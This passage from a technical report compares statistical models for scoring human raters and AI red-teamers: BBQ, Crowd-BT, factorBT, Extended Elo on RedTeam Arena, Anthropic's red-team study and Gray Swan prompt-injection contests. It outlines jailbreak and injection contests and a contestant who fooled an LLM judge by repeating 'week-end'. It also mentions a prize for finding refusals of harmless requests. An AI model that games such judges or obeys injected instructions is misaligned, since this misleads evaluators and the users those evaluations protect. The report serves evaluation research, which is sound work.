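The evaluator chooses the constants α and β to reflect what they believe about raters before seeing any votes. Aczel and colleagues set them to 10 and 2, which adds ten imaginary votes, nine of them counted as genuine judgements. If a rater picks the 90% favourite in 32 of 40 comparisons, the weights sum to about 31.7, and *q* becomes (31.7 + 9)/50, or 0.81.

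Finally, the weights go into the strengths. If *W* is the total weight of the votes for item *i*, and *M* is the total weight of all votes between *i* and *j*, then

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \frac{W_i + a - 1}{\sum_{j \ne i} \frac{M_{ij}}{\lambda_i + \lambda_j} + b}$$

where *a* and *b* play the same part for items as α and β do for raters. A win with weight 0.44 counts as 0.44 of a win. The new strengths change the value of *y* for every vote, and the loop begins again. This procedure, known as expectation–maximisation, never makes the fit worse from one pass to the next, although it can stop at a solution that is only the best in its neighbourhood. Aczel and colleagues stop when no item's score moves by more than one point on an Elo-like scale.

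The prior belief about raters matters more than it might seem. The table below works through 40 votes on pairs with a 90% favourite, starting from *q* = 0.8 and holding the strengths fixed:

| Votes for the favourite | *q* after one pass | *q* once settled | Settled *q* without the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 40 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 36 of 40 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 1 |
| 32 of 40 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
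| 20 of 40 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0 |
| No votes yet | 0.90 | 0.90 | None |

An annotator who decides 40 votes by coin toss still gets a *q* of 0.51. A newcomer with no votes gets 0.90 and outranks someone who picked the favourite in 32 of 40 votes. A newcomer's first few votes can't move the ranking of answers much, but the ranking of people is unfair unless everyone has cast a similar number of votes. An evaluator who wants to pay or dismiss people based on *q* should at least check how uncertain each value is.

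The top row is also a problem, because the person who picks a 90% favourite every time scores higher than a perfect rater, who would pick it 36 times in 40 under the Bradley–Terry model. Without the prior, both score 1, the maximum value of *q*. Crowd-BT has no prior on raters in its basic form, and ties at the top are common. When Chen and colleagues applied it to 12,728 judgements of which of two texts was harder to read, it rated roughly half of the 624 annotators as perfect. Each annotator had made about 20 judgements. That may be fine for weighting votes, but it doesn't rank those annotators against each other.

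### Guessing and poor discrimination

BBQ and Crowd-BT both model a bad rater as someone who sometimes ignores the material and is therefore just as likely to make a mistake on an obvious pair as on a close one. Many weak raters instead read everything and get the obvious pairs right, but cannot see fine distinctions.

Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, use a model that suits such people better. It multiplies the difference between the two items' log-strengths by a positive number for each rater, their precision. A rater with low precision perceives all differences as smaller than they are. Compare someone with *q* = 0.5 in BBQ and someone with a precision of 0.5:

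| Favourite's chance with a perfect rater | Rater who guesses half the time | Rater with half the precision |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 55% |
| 99% | 75% | 91% |

Close pairs can't distinguish a guesser from a careful rater. The guesser fails far more often on easy pairs, so an evaluator who suspects guessing should include some. Precision also has no upper limit, so a rater who picks a 90% favourite 40 times out of 40 is rated as unusually consistent and no longer ties with one who picks it 36 times.

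Xie and colleagues prove that when raters differ in precision, a model that estimates those differences gives more exact item scores, with enough data, than one that assumes all raters are alike. The proof assumes that the model is correct, which an evaluator cannot be sure of. Chen and colleagues compared the two kinds of model on the reading texts, whose true difficulty they knew. Plain Bradley–Terry put 68.2% of pairs in the right order, a precision-style model 68.6%, and Crowd-BT 69.8%. These gains are small, but Chen and colleagues describe the annotators on this task as fairly good to begin with.

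### What BBQ's experiments found

Aczel and colleagues compared BBQ with two alternatives. The first, Bayes-BT, is a Bradley–Terry model that puts a prior on item strengths but does not model rater quality. For the second, labeled Crowd-BT, they used Google Research code that they describe as a simplified version of the 2013 method, so the results are weak evidence of how well the original performs.

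They used datasets of people's choices between chat models (HUMAINE and MT-Bench) and between image-compression methods (the rest). To simulate repeating a study, they randomly drew as many raters as the original pool had, allowing repeats. They then refitted each model and checked whether the right item came first. They did this 10,000 times for each dataset, except HUMAINE, for which they did it 1,000 times.

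| Dataset | Raters | Votes per rater | Bayes-BT | Google's Crowd-BT | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUMAINE | 1,977 | 53 | 97.4% | 82.7% | 98.5% |
| MT-Bench | 65 | 52 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| WD | 5 | 3,332 | 100% | 99.3% | 100% |
| HiFiC | 20 | 261 | 100% | 98.6% | 100% |
| ConHa | 40 | 38 | 57.3% | 66.6% | 77.1% |
| IHQ, all raters | 112 | 36 | 75.3% | 85.5% | 99.3% |
| IHQ, screened | 50 | 40 | 98.9% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
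| IHQ, unscreened | 62 | 33 | 23.6% | 32.4% | 61.4% |

For HUMAINE and IHQ, "right" means first on a separate public leaderboard. For the others it means first in the ranking from the full dataset, so those rows measure stability more than accuracy.

IHQ is the most informative dataset because it divides the raters by something other than their votes. Raters judged which of two compressed images looked more like the original. The 50 screened raters had spent a few minutes on tests of colour vision, contrast sensitivity and display quality, and had done some training comparisons. With their votes, all three models found the best method nearly every time, so accounting for rater quality made little difference. With votes from the 62 unscreened raters, BBQ found the best method 61% of the time, compared with 32% and 24% for the other two models. That is a large improvement, but all three models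 did far better with screened raters.

The gain is also confined to the top of the ranking. Aczel and colleagues measured agreement over the whole order with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. With the unscreened raters, BBQ scored 0.843 and Bayes-BT 0.837. The 28 compression methods form 378 pairs, so the difference is about one pair.

Their own checks suggest that estimating rater quality is not the only way to get the gain. On the full IHQ pool, Bayes-BT's success rate rose from 77% to 99.5% when they gave it a much stronger prior on item strengths, with no information about raters, although Kendall's tau fell from 0.924 to 0.904. But when they set BBQ's prior so that almost every rater had to be good, its success rate fell from 99% to 80%. So the quality estimates contribute under the standard settings, but an evaluator who only wants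 to know which item is best might do as well by tuning a simpler model.

Aczel and Theis worked for Mabyduck, a company whose services include rating raters with Bradley–Terry models, and Mabyduck paid for the study that produced IHQ. They declare both facts in the paper. The biggest gains are on IHQ, and the next clearest are on ConHa, which Aczel and Wattenhofer had published earlier. These ties don't make the results wrong, and others can rerun the comparison on IHQ because it is public. A test on unscreened raters from an unconnected group would be more informative than another run on these datasets.

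More importantly for ranking people, resampling raters tests the order of the items, not whether the raters would come out in the same order if they each judged a second batch.

### Estimated quality and agreement with the ranking

Aczel and colleagues come closest to checking the scores assigned to people when they compare each rater's *q* with how often that rater agreed with the final ranking. The correlation was 0.55 for the 50 screened raters and 0.72 for the 62 unscreened ones. They take this as validation that the model can identify reliable evaluators.

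But the method nearly guarantees this correlation. BBQ raises *q* when a rater's votes match the current ranking and lowers it when they don't. If every rater judged the same number of pairs, each with the same 90% favourite, *q* would always rise with agreement. The correlation would be strong even if the whole pool were wrong, because *q* and agreement both compare raters with the pool's ranking. Each rater's votes also help to form that ranking, which inflates agreement a little with 112 raters and could inflate it a lot in a dataset like WD, which has five.

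The correlations are not higher partly because simple agreement counts every disagreement equally, while BBQ penalises a vote against a strong favourite far more than one in a close contest. The prior also pulls the scores of people with few votes towards 0.9. Screened raters probably differ less from one another too, which lowers any correlation among them.

Some unscreened raters agreed with the ranking less than half the time. Aczel and colleagues call this systematic disagreement, but with about 33 votes each, a person who guesses will also fall below half about half the time. The low scorers were mostly in the unscreened group, which is better evidence that *q* measures a real difference between raters. This evidence is small but independent, because the vision tests did not use anyone's votes.

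Proper validation needs a standard from outside the pool, such as the true rater quality known in a simulation. Chen and colleagues found correlations of 0.95 to 0.97 between true and estimated η when 100 simulated raters cast 40 votes each. Marking the same votes against an answer key would give roughly 0.96. However, the simulated raters varied widely in quality, and a quarter of them did worse than chance. If real raters' true accuracy averaged 80% with a standard deviation of five percentage points, even an answer key would give a correlation of only about 0.62 from 40 votes each.

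Projects can check raters against an outside standard by mixing in pairs with known answers or by having experts rejudge a sample. Without this check, a rater's score is only the model's estimate of how well their choices fit the pool's ranking.

### Raters who favour one side of the screen

A common fault is clicking the left-hand answer regardless of its quality, which is neither choosing at random nor reversing the ranking. Some people do this every time to finish quickly, and others only when they are tired or can't decide. If the software places answers at random, a person who always clicks left agrees with the ranking about half the time, so Crowd-BT gives them an η near 0.5 and BBQ gives them a low *q*. Both models then give the person's votes less weight, but the scores don't show the cause.

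Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, estimate the cause as well. Their model, factorBT, supposes that a rater sometimes judges and otherwise follows a personal preference for some irrelevant feature, such as the side of the screen:

$$P(k \text{ prefers } i \text{ to } j) = q_k\,\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\lambda_j} + (1-q_k)\,b_k$$

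Here *b* is the chance that a rater who is not judging picks the side that *i* is on. With *b* fixed at one half, this is the formula BBQ used seven years later. BBQ adds the priors and the estimation loop.

Knowing the side preference makes some votes more useful. Suppose a rater judges 60% of the time and clicks left otherwise. If they choose the favourite 90% of the time when judging, they pick it 94% of the time overall when it is on the left and 54% when it is on the right. BBQ averages these to 74%, estimates *q* as 0.6, and gives every vote for the favourite a weight of 0.73. FactorBT gives a vote for the favourite a weight of 1 when it is on the right, because this rater never clicks right without judging, and 0.57 when it is on the left.

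To test this, Bugakova and colleagues took the reading-difficulty judgements and added simulated workers who always chose the first passage, until there were as many of them as real workers. Only factorBT kept its accuracy. The other methods probably lost accuracy partly because simulated workers who see a pair in the same order all vote the same way, and so look like consistent raters. Shuffling the order separately for each person is free and removes that agreement.

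The results of Bugakova and colleagues' second test were less clear. They compared search results from Yandex and Google, and spoiled Google's queries so that Yandex should win. They then added some workers who always clicked left and others who always chose Yandex. Crowd-BT, which has no term for either habit, looked steadier than factorBT, and they do not explain why. A possible explanation is that the pro-Yandex workers were biased towards the correct answer, so a model that scored them as excellent raters would do well by accident.

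Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators*, try to identify biased raters. They model each vote as the difference between two items' scores, plus the rater's side preference, plus noise, and assume that most raters' side preference is exactly zero. They then allow raters a non-zero preference one at a time, starting with those whose votes are hardest to explain without one. To decide where to stop, they give each rater a decoy, an artificial variable that statistically resembles the rater's real one but has no effect on the votes. If decoys start to enter the model alongside real raters, the later discoveries are probably false. They set the limit so that about 10% of the flagged raters should be unbiased.

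In one dataset, 94 volunteers made 14,011 judgements of which of two people in photographs was older. The method flagged 17 of the volunteers, including these four:

| Clicks on the left | Clicks on the right |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0 |
| 191 | 9 |
| 90 | 270 |
| 32 | 48 |

The first two are easy to spot. The last is much less obvious and may be one of the one or two false positives expected among 17.

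Counting left and right clicks is not enough to identify an unreliable annotator, even when all the clicks are on one side. Two annotators of the reading texts each clicked left six times out of six. One agreed with the overall ranking on five of the six pairs and the other on three, and the method flagged only the second. Comparing choices with the ranking is the right principle, since the better answers may have been on the left, but a difference of two votes is weak evidence for treating two people differently.

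A side preference is not always a fault. When two answers are equally good and the software doesn't allow a tie, always clicking left is no worse than tossing a coin. Clicking left is a concern when the other answer is clearly better, but even then the software may be the cause. In a set of image-quality judgements, Xu and colleagues flagged 20 people for one reference image, 13 of whom had clicked left every time. When the researchers checked the platform, they found that it selected the left-hand button by default.

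## Rating red-teamers by the outcomes of their attacks

An evaluator can score red-teamers by whether their attacks succeed, without measuring their agreement with other people. But some targets are much harder to break than others, and a person or program has to decide whether each attack worked. RedTeam Arena estimates the difficulty of each target, and Anthropic adjusted for difficulty in its 2022 study, but the largest public contests mostly ignore it.

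### Extended Elo

In Bad Words, the first game on RedTeam Arena, the site picks a language model and a forbidden phrase at random and gives the player 60 seconds to make the model say the phrase. LMSYS rates the players with a method that it introduced in September 2024 and calls Extended Elo. The chance that the player wins is

$$p = \frac{e^{\beta_{\text{player}}}}{e^{\beta_{\text{player}}} + e^{\beta_{\text{model}} + \beta_{\text{prompt}}}}$$

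Each β is a strength on a logarithmic scale, where one unit equals about 174 Elo points. The "prompt" is the phrase. The player faces the model and the phrase together, so their strengths add. Suppose a player of strength 1.2 draws a model of strength 0.8 and a phrase of strength 0.9. The opponent's combined strength is 1.7, and the player's chance of winning is 3.32/(3.32 + 5.47), or 38%.

After each round, LMSYS moves all three strengths a small step in the direction that would have made the result more likely. Working out that step gives

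$$\beta_{\text{player}} \leftarrow \beta_{\text{player}} + \eta\,(Y - p)$$

$$\beta_{\text{model}} \leftarrow \beta_{\text{model}} - \eta\,(Y - p)$$

$$\beta_{\text{prompt}} \leftarrow \beta_{\text{prompt}} - \eta\,(Y - p)$$

where *Y* is 1 if the player wins and 0 if they lose. The learning rate η does the job of the K-factor, and a K of 32 corresponds to an η of about 0.18. If η is 0.1 and the player in the example wins, their strength rises by 0.062 to 1.262, while the model falls to 0.738 and the phrase to 0.838. The player's chance in a rematch goes from 38% to 42%. Without the phrase, these would be ordinary Elo updates between a player and a model. With it, three numbers move instead of two, so at the same η a single result changes the prediction about one and a half times as much.

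LMSYS could have used ordinary Elo and treated every combination of model and phrase as a separate opponent. With 20 models and 500 phrases, that would mean estimating 10,000 strengths instead of the 520 needed when models and phrases are rated separately. In 50,000 rounds, each combination would come up only five times on average, compared with 2,500 for each model and 100 for each phrase. The advantage of rating them separately grows with the size of the game, because doubling the numbers of models and phrases quadruples the number of combinations but only doubles the number of separate strengths.

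Extended Elo also improves players' ratings. When an average player draws a combination that they should beat 90% of the time, but that nobody has played before, ordinary Elo gives the combination the default strength, so the player's expected win rate is only 50%. A win then earns five times as many points as it should. Extended Elo can rate the new combination as easy from the start if other players have beaten the same model with other phrases, and other models with the same phrase.

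The formula is simpler because it assumes that a phrase adds the same difficulty to every model. This will sometimes be wrong, for example when a developer has trained one model to avoid a particular kind of language. The site draws targets at random, so every player eventually gets a similar mix of the phrase and model pairs that the formula gets wrong, but over a few dozen rounds some players will be luckier than others.

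Adding 1 to every model's strength and subtracting 1 from every phrase's strength would not change any prediction, so the ratings can't show whether models or phrases contribute more to difficulty in general. Comparisons between two players or two models are still meaningful.

### How to count a player who quits

LMSYS's post defines *Y* as 1 "if the player won (or forfeited)". Taken literally, this means that quitting raises a player's rating as much as winning does, so someone could reach the top of the leaderboard by quitting every round. The player in the example would gain 0.062 by giving up, and the model and phrase would look weaker.

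This is probably a slip in the post rather than a rule of the game, but the LMSYS instructions for running the code describe the rounds and the leaderboard without mentioning forfeits. Anyone who wants to use the ratings should check how the code records them, because it can make a big difference. Suppose a player faces 100 opponents rated 1500, beats 40, loses to 30 and quits against the other 30. The rating that fits this record depends on the treatment of the forfeits:

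| Forfeits count as | Win rate | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Wins | 70% | 1647 |
| Nothing (left out) | 57% | 1550 |
| Losses | 40% | 1430 |

People mostly quit when they are losing, so leaving forfeits out of the ratings rewards them for hiding their failures. Counting forfeits as losses is better in a game that lasts only a minute, although it will penalize the occasional player whose connection fails.

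### From pairwise choices to a score for each person

Ganguli and colleagues, at Anthropic, wanted to measure how badly an AI assistant had behaved, not just whether an attack succeeded. They recruited 324 crowdworkers, 307 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 through the freelance platform Upwork. The workers made 38,961 attacks on models that the researchers assigned at random without identifying them. The researchers then used the workers' choices to estimate each worker's effectiveness in three steps.

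The researchers began by training a preference model on the workers' choices of the more harmful reply, to predict which reply workers would find less harmful. They deliberately left "harmful" undefined. The preference model's red-teaming data came from attacks on one target, a 52-billion-parameter model prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless. The researchers collected 17,739 attacks on this target, far more than on any other, to have enough training data.

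Next, the preference model scored every reply in every conversation, giving lower scores to more harmful replies. The lowest score in a conversation became the score of the attack. Ganguli and colleagues found that using the average instead made little difference to their results about AI models. When ranking people, however, using the lowest score favours long conversations. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest of four will on average be about one point lower than a single score, even if the red-teamer is no more skilled.

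Finally, the researchers fitted a random-intercept model, which gives each person a number of their own:

$$y_{ij} = \mu_{ij} + u_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

*y* is the score of person *i*'s attack *j*, and μ is the score expected under the circumstances, such as the target's size and safety training. The random intercept *u* is the amount by which this person's scores usually differ from μ, so a negative *u* means an effective red-teamer. ε is the remaining variation. Under the model, people's intercepts follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ², and ε has variance σ². The software estimates both variances from the data.

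### Shrinkage

The obvious estimate of a person's *u* is the average difference between their scores and the expected ones. Call it *r̄*. With only a few attacks, this average could be extreme by luck, so a random-intercept model pulls it towards zero:

$$\hat u_i = \frac{n_i}{n_i + \sigma^2/\tau^2}\;\bar r_i$$

where *n* is the person's number of attacks. The fraction in front is the reliability of that person's average, as defined at the start of this report, because σ²/*n* is the error variance of an average of *n* attacks. Suppose σ² is ten times τ², so that one person's attacks vary much more than people do:

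| Red-teamer | Attacks | Average difference | Share kept | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 5 | −1.5 | 33% | −0.50 |
| Fay | 20 | −1.0 | 67% | −0.67 |
| Eli | 100 | −0.8 | 91% | −0.73 |
| Newcomer | 0 | None | 0% | 0 |

Dana has the best average and Eli the worst of the three, but shrinkage reverses their order. This is sensible for predicting how each person will do next, but as a ranking it is harder on people who have done little work. If τ is 0.5, there is still about a 30% chance that Dana is more effective than Eli, and someone choosing whom to invite back might prefer to give Dana another twenty attacks. A newcomer does start at the average, though, which seems fairer than BBQ's starting quality of 0.90.

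Shrinkage also assumes that each attack is independent evidence. Fifty attacks with a correlation of 0.2 carry as much information as fewer than five independent ones, so in this example the model should keep about 32% of that person's average. It would instead keep 83%, because it treats all fifty as independent. Estimates for the crowdworkers who reused a template would therefore look much more certain than they are.

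The expected score μ includes the platform that each person came from, so a person's intercept compares them with others on the same platform. If the 17 people from Upwork were all excellent, the model would attribute much of their success to Upwork. To compare people across platforms, a manager would have to add the platform's effect back to each intercept.

The model also adjusts for the harmfulness of the attack plan each worker wrote beforehand, again as scored by the preference model. A more harmful aim should lead to a more harmful reply, so a worker who chose one gets less credit for the same reply. But choosing a promising aim is arguably part of a red-teamer's skill.

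Both adjustments made sense in the original study because Ganguli and colleagues wanted to know whether differences between AI models really came from differences between the people attacking them. Their main findings held up after the adjustments. The ranking of people was a by-product. It showed that some workers were much more effective than others, but an employer who wanted to use it would need to reconsider what the statistical model should adjust for.

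### The same people made the attacks and the measure

About 50 of the workers, or 15%, made about 80% of the attacks. They therefore probably made most of the pairwise choices used to train the preference model to judge harmfulness, and that model then scored all the workers, including them.

If the most prolific workers mostly try to provoke insults, and pick the ruder reply whenever they have a choice, the preference model will learn that rudeness is harmful but may not detect dishonesty. A worker who specialises in getting an assistant to give subtly dishonest advice will then get poor scores for good attacks. An annotator with unusual taste faces the same problem when a pool's votes form the shared ranking, but here each person's influence on the standard grows with the number of attacks they make. Mechanical Turk workers earned a fixed amount for every five conversations, so the pay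 gave more influence to people who worked fast.

This circularity is limited because each choice compared two replies in one conversation, so workers could not vote for their own attacks over someone else's. It also doesn't matter much who supplies the choices if everyone has roughly the same idea of harm.

A more serious problem is that two of the four kinds of target were built using the preference model that also scored the attacks. One kind generated sixteen replies and showed the worker the two that the preference model scored as least harmful. The other was trained by reinforcement learning to score well on it. If the preference model fails to detect some kind of harm, these targets are especially likely to produce that harm, and the scoring will miss it too. A red-teamer who finds such a weakness gets no credit for it, even though the developer badly needs to know about it.

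An evaluator could measure the effect on the ranking of people by dividing the workers into ten groups and training ten preference models, each without the choices of one group. Each worker's attacks could then be scored by the model trained without that worker's choices. Training another model without the choices of the 50 most prolific workers would show how much the ranking depends on their preferences. If either change altered many people's ranks, the original ranking would not be a safe basis for pay.

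### Self-reports and reviewers

Ganguli and colleagues had two other sources of evidence about whether an attack worked. After each conversation, workers rated their own success from 0 to 4, and by these ratings about 35% of attacks succeeded. Attacks that workers rated as more successful tended to get scores indicating more harm from the preference model, but the scores varied widely at each level of self-rated success.

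The two measures led to different conclusions about AI models. By the preference model's scores, models trained with reinforcement learning were harder to attack the larger they were, but the workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. Those comparisons average over more than a thousand attacks per model. Most red-teamers made far fewer, so the choice of measure could easily change how individuals rank.

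Self-ratings are a particularly poor way to rank red-teamers. A random intercept fitted to them would combine a worker's skill with how generously they rate themselves, so a worker who always gives themselves a 4 would rank first. Assigning targets at random does not help, because each worker still rates all of their own attacks. The preference model may be an odd measure of harm, but it at least applies the same standard to everybody.

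The other evidence is a random sample of 1,000 attacks on two of the largest models, each rated by three reviewers. Agreement (kappa) was 0.32 on the five-point scale, 0.49 when ratings were reduced to success or failure, and 0.55 when the attacker's own rating was excluded. The researchers described overall agreement as poor to fair.

Even the best of these figures leaves enough error to blur a ranking. Suppose that half of all attacks really succeed, and that reviewers make mistakes independently and equally often in both directions. A kappa of 0.55 then means that two reviewers agree 77.5% of the time, which implies that each is wrong about 13% of the time. The table shows what this does to two red-teamers whose true success rates are 60% and 40%:

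| Who judges | Share of wrong verdicts | Apparent success rates |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 13% | 57% and 43% |
| Majority of three reviewers | 5% | 59% and 41% |

Adding reviewers would correct random mistakes like these, but not mistakes that reviewers share. Some attacks in the study asked for dangerous technical instructions, and the researchers weren't sure that crowdworkers could tell whether the answers were right. If reviewers can't tell either, they may all count a confident but useless answer as a success. The preference model could learn the same mistake from the crowdworkers' choices, and red-teamers who get such answers would rank too high.

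### Counting breaks in public contests

Public contests use much simpler scores. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, a month-long contest in 2025, gave participants a list of specific behaviours that an AI agent should avoid. A participant scored one break for each behaviour they got from each model. Repeats earned nothing, so people could not run up a score by breaking the same model in the same way. With 44 behaviours and 22 models, the maximum was 968 breaks, and the five leaders each had 924.

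The organisers divided the prize money between several kinds of achievement:

| Prize money | How to win it |
|---|---|
| $86,000 | Have one of the highest numbers of breaks, in a single week or overall |
| $45,000 | Make any break, with the money divided equally between breaks |
| $25,800 | Be the first to get every new behaviour from a given model |
| $10,000 | Find the most cases of a model refusing a harmless request |
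| $5,000 | Be one of the first 50 newcomers to make a break |

According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which analyses the contest's results, the contest had several leaderboards to encourage different strategies and levels of skill. However, the offer of fast-tracked job interviews depended only on the overall number of breaks.

If everyone attacks every target under the same conditions, a plain count of successful attacks ranks people in the same order as the Rasch model from psychology. This model treats each target like an exam question, and the chance of success depends on the difference between the person's strength and the target's, with the same logistic form as Extended Elo. People with equal counts get equal strengths and people with higher counts get higher ones, even if some targets are much harder than others. Estimating the difficulty of each target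 changes only the size of the gaps between people.

In practice, participants choose their targets, so they face different mixes of models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed a later Gray Swan contest with 13 models and 464 participants. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, so the average participant tried about four of the 13. The organisers gave the models different false names for each participant so that people couldn't choose by reputation, but they could still move on from any model that seemed too hard.

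The 464 participants include everyone whose attempts remained after the researchers removed duplicates and a pilot round, whether or not they ever succeeded. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, by CAISI, the US government centre that helped with the analysis, likewise describes more than 250,000 attempts by over 400 participants. The study's 8,648 successful attacks therefore cannot be assumed to come from 464 successful red-teamers.

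A count can also reflect how long someone has participated. In Proving Ground, Gray Swan releases four new behaviours every week, awards ten points for every break, and lets latecomers complete old challenges. Points only accumulate. Someone who makes five breaks a week for a year earns 2,600 points, while someone who makes twenty a week for twelve weeks earns 2,400. The first person ranks higher on the global leaderboard, but most employers would probably rather hire the second. Breaks per week of activity would be more informative, and so would an Elo rating, which can fall.

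Some contests rank only teams. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025) reported 621 participants in 224 teams. The winning team had one member, who solved 36 levels, so the team's rank was also that person's rank. For larger teams, the leaderboard does not show who did the work.

### Failures that cost nothing

Counting successful attacks ignores failed attempts, so the score depends partly on how much time people have. It also discards most of the information a rating system would need to adjust for difficulty.

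Dziemian and colleagues found that 0.5% of chats with Claude Opus 4.5 led to a successful attack, compared with 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Suppose a participant has exactly these chances of success, and an Elo-type system with learning rate η updates their rating after each chat:

| Target | Gain from a success | Loss from a failure | Net change after 1 success in 200 chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.995η | 0.005η | 0 |
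| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.915η | 0.085η | −16η |

For simplicity, the last column holds the ratings fixed. A success against the harder model adds only 9% more to a red-teamer's rating than a success against the easier one, because both are surprising. But a failure against the easier model subtracts 17 times as much as a failure against the harder one. One success in 200 chats is therefore an average result against Claude but a terrible one against Gemini. A contest that counts breaks would give both results one point.

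Separate evidence suggests that breaking a hard target takes a better attack. Dziemian and colleagues tried a sample of successful attacks against every model. Those that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

The differences between targets were smaller in the earlier, month-long contest. In a snapshot on Gray Swan's *Agent Red-Teaming Leaderboard*, participants needed about 69 chats per break against the reasoning version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 30 against a model code-named Arcturus. The order near the top would probably have been much the same if harder targets had been worth more, since the leaders had broken nearly everything. Participants in the middle could gain more by choosing easy targets.

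One problem with penalising failures is deciding what counts as a failure. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, participants could chat with a model as often as they liked and submit an attack for judging only when they thought it had worked. They succeeded in 3.2% of their 271,588 chats, but in 12.8% of their 67,634 submissions. An Elo system that counted every unsuccessful chat as a loss would penalise people for experimenting, which is how they find new attacks. Counting only unsuccessful submissions would reward people for being cautious about what they submit. RedTeam Arena avoids this problem by giving every round a fixed length and a clear end.

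The 2024 contest at SaTML, a conference on trustworthy machine learning, did count attempts. According to *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024), the best attack was the one that extracted the most secrets from the defended models in the fewest attempts. Teams still held 137,063 chats, so the rule did not stop them from trying many times. Only 35 of the 163 registered teams broke even one defence, so the results could not be used to rank the other 128 against each other.

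When failed attempts carry no penalty, red-teamers can make up for less skill by trying more often. Language models can respond differently to the same input, so an attack that works 5% of the time has a 95% chance of working at least once in 60 tries. It then earns the same point as an attack that works every time. Dziemian and colleagues judged each submission only once, and many of the successful attacks failed when the researchers retried them on the same model. A contest could run every submission ten times and score it by the fraction of runs that succeed, although the researchers considered repeated testing impractical with so many attacks. Retesting only the leaders' successful attacks, which decide the prizes, would take fewer runs.

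The distribution of effort suggests that persistence matters a lot. The 50 most active participants account for about 88% of the chats, and the 50 top-ranked participants account for about 88% of the successes. If these are the same people, they succeeded about as often per chat as everyone else and reached the top by doing more chats. They may have been more skilled but attacked harder targets, which the counts alone can't show. The other 414 participants had about 1,000 successes in total, an average of two or three each, which is too few to rank them reliably.

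The rule against repeated breaks also does not ensure that each break is a new idea. Dziemian and colleagues found a family of 63 nearly identical successful attacks, all from one participant, that covered 21 behaviours and nine models. The participant deserves credit for finding such a widely effective attack, but 63 successes from one idea are weaker evidence of what they will find next than 63 from many ideas would be.

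### Automated judges and appeals

Ganguli and colleagues used people's choices to train a general measure of harm. Gray Swan's contests instead set out in advance what the AI agent has to do for an attack to succeed. In the month-long contest, a program checked for some behaviours, such as changing another user's records. For behaviours that needed interpretation, three language models voted on whether the attack had met the criteria. Some behaviours required both checks.

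The later Gray Swan contest added a requirement that the agent's final answer not reveal the attack. In most scenarios, a program checked the agent's actions and a language model scored its answer from 0 to 10, with a pass mark of 7. Dziemian and colleagues chose that mark based on experience with earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data. A different mark could change red-teamers' ranks, especially for those whose successful attacks often only just passed.

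These automated judges are more consistent than a changing group of crowdworkers, but participants can learn to exploit them. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a behaviour that required an agent to write in French, against its instructions. One participant passed by having it repeat the word "week-end" a hundred times. A judge that makes a mistake like this will probably make it again, so a participant who discovers the mistake can get credit for several breaks that someone who follows the spirit of the rules will miss.

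Appeals can correct some false failures but not false successes, because participants have no reason to appeal against their own successes. In the month-long contest, a participant whose attack was judged a failure could appeal to a stronger language model, and then to a person at the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers found the false successes by reading some of the submissions afterwards, and used a stricter judge when they selected attacks for a later benchmark. To check a ranking of people, the organisers could have someone review a random sample of each leading participant's breaks before awarding prizes.

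Judges can also choose the winners directly. For its *DEF CON 33* contest, Gray Swan offered four $250 prizes for the submissions that most impressed the judges, and told participants that more interesting attacks would do better. This can reward an original attack that a count would treat like any other. But the result depends on the judges' taste, and the prizes don't rank the participants who didn't win one.

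## Comparing people's work, and how much evidence a ranking needs

Evaluators can also rank people by asking judges to compare their work, two pieces at a time. Education researchers call this comparative judgement and use it to grade essays and portfolios, so most of the evidence about its reliability comes from schools. These researchers found that the usual measure of reliability could be very high even when a ranking was partly due to chance.

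### Comparative judgement in schools

The psychologist Louis Thurstone laid the basis for ranking by paired comparison in 1927. He reasoned that although we can't directly observe how strongly an essay or a sound impresses a person, we can ask them which of two makes the stronger impression. Enough of these answers let us place each object on a scale. *Scale Separation Reliability* (Verhavert, De Maeyer and colleagues, 2017) explains that his method becomes the Bradley–Terry model after a few simplifying assumptions and a switch from the normal curve to the logistic one.

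Alastair Pollitt, a British assessment researcher, brought the method into education in the 1990s. He argued that it removes the effect of differences in severity between examiners. A harsh examiner may think two essays poor and a lenient one may think both good, but they can still agree on which is better. Differences in taste still affect the results, because an examiner who values originality over accuracy will do so in every comparison.

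Kimbell (2021), in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, describes a 2009 trial that he helped run. Twenty-eight judges, mostly teachers, made 3,416 comparisons between 357 design portfolios from schools, covering less than 6% of the possible pairs. To manage with so few, the software chose pairs adaptively, using the results so far. The first four rounds followed the Swiss system from chess tournaments, which pairs contestants with the same number of wins. After that, the software looked for pairs in which the stronger portfolio had about a two-in-three chance of winning.

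Comparisons between closely matched people are more informative. If the favourite wins with probability *p*, the information in one comparison is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is one half. A comparison gives about 90% of the maximum information when the favourite wins two times in three, but less than a fifth when the favourite wins 95% of the time.

### How adaptive pairing inflates reliability

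The usual measure of reliability in this field is separation reliability:

$$\text{separation reliability} = \frac{SD^2 - MSE}{SD^2}$$

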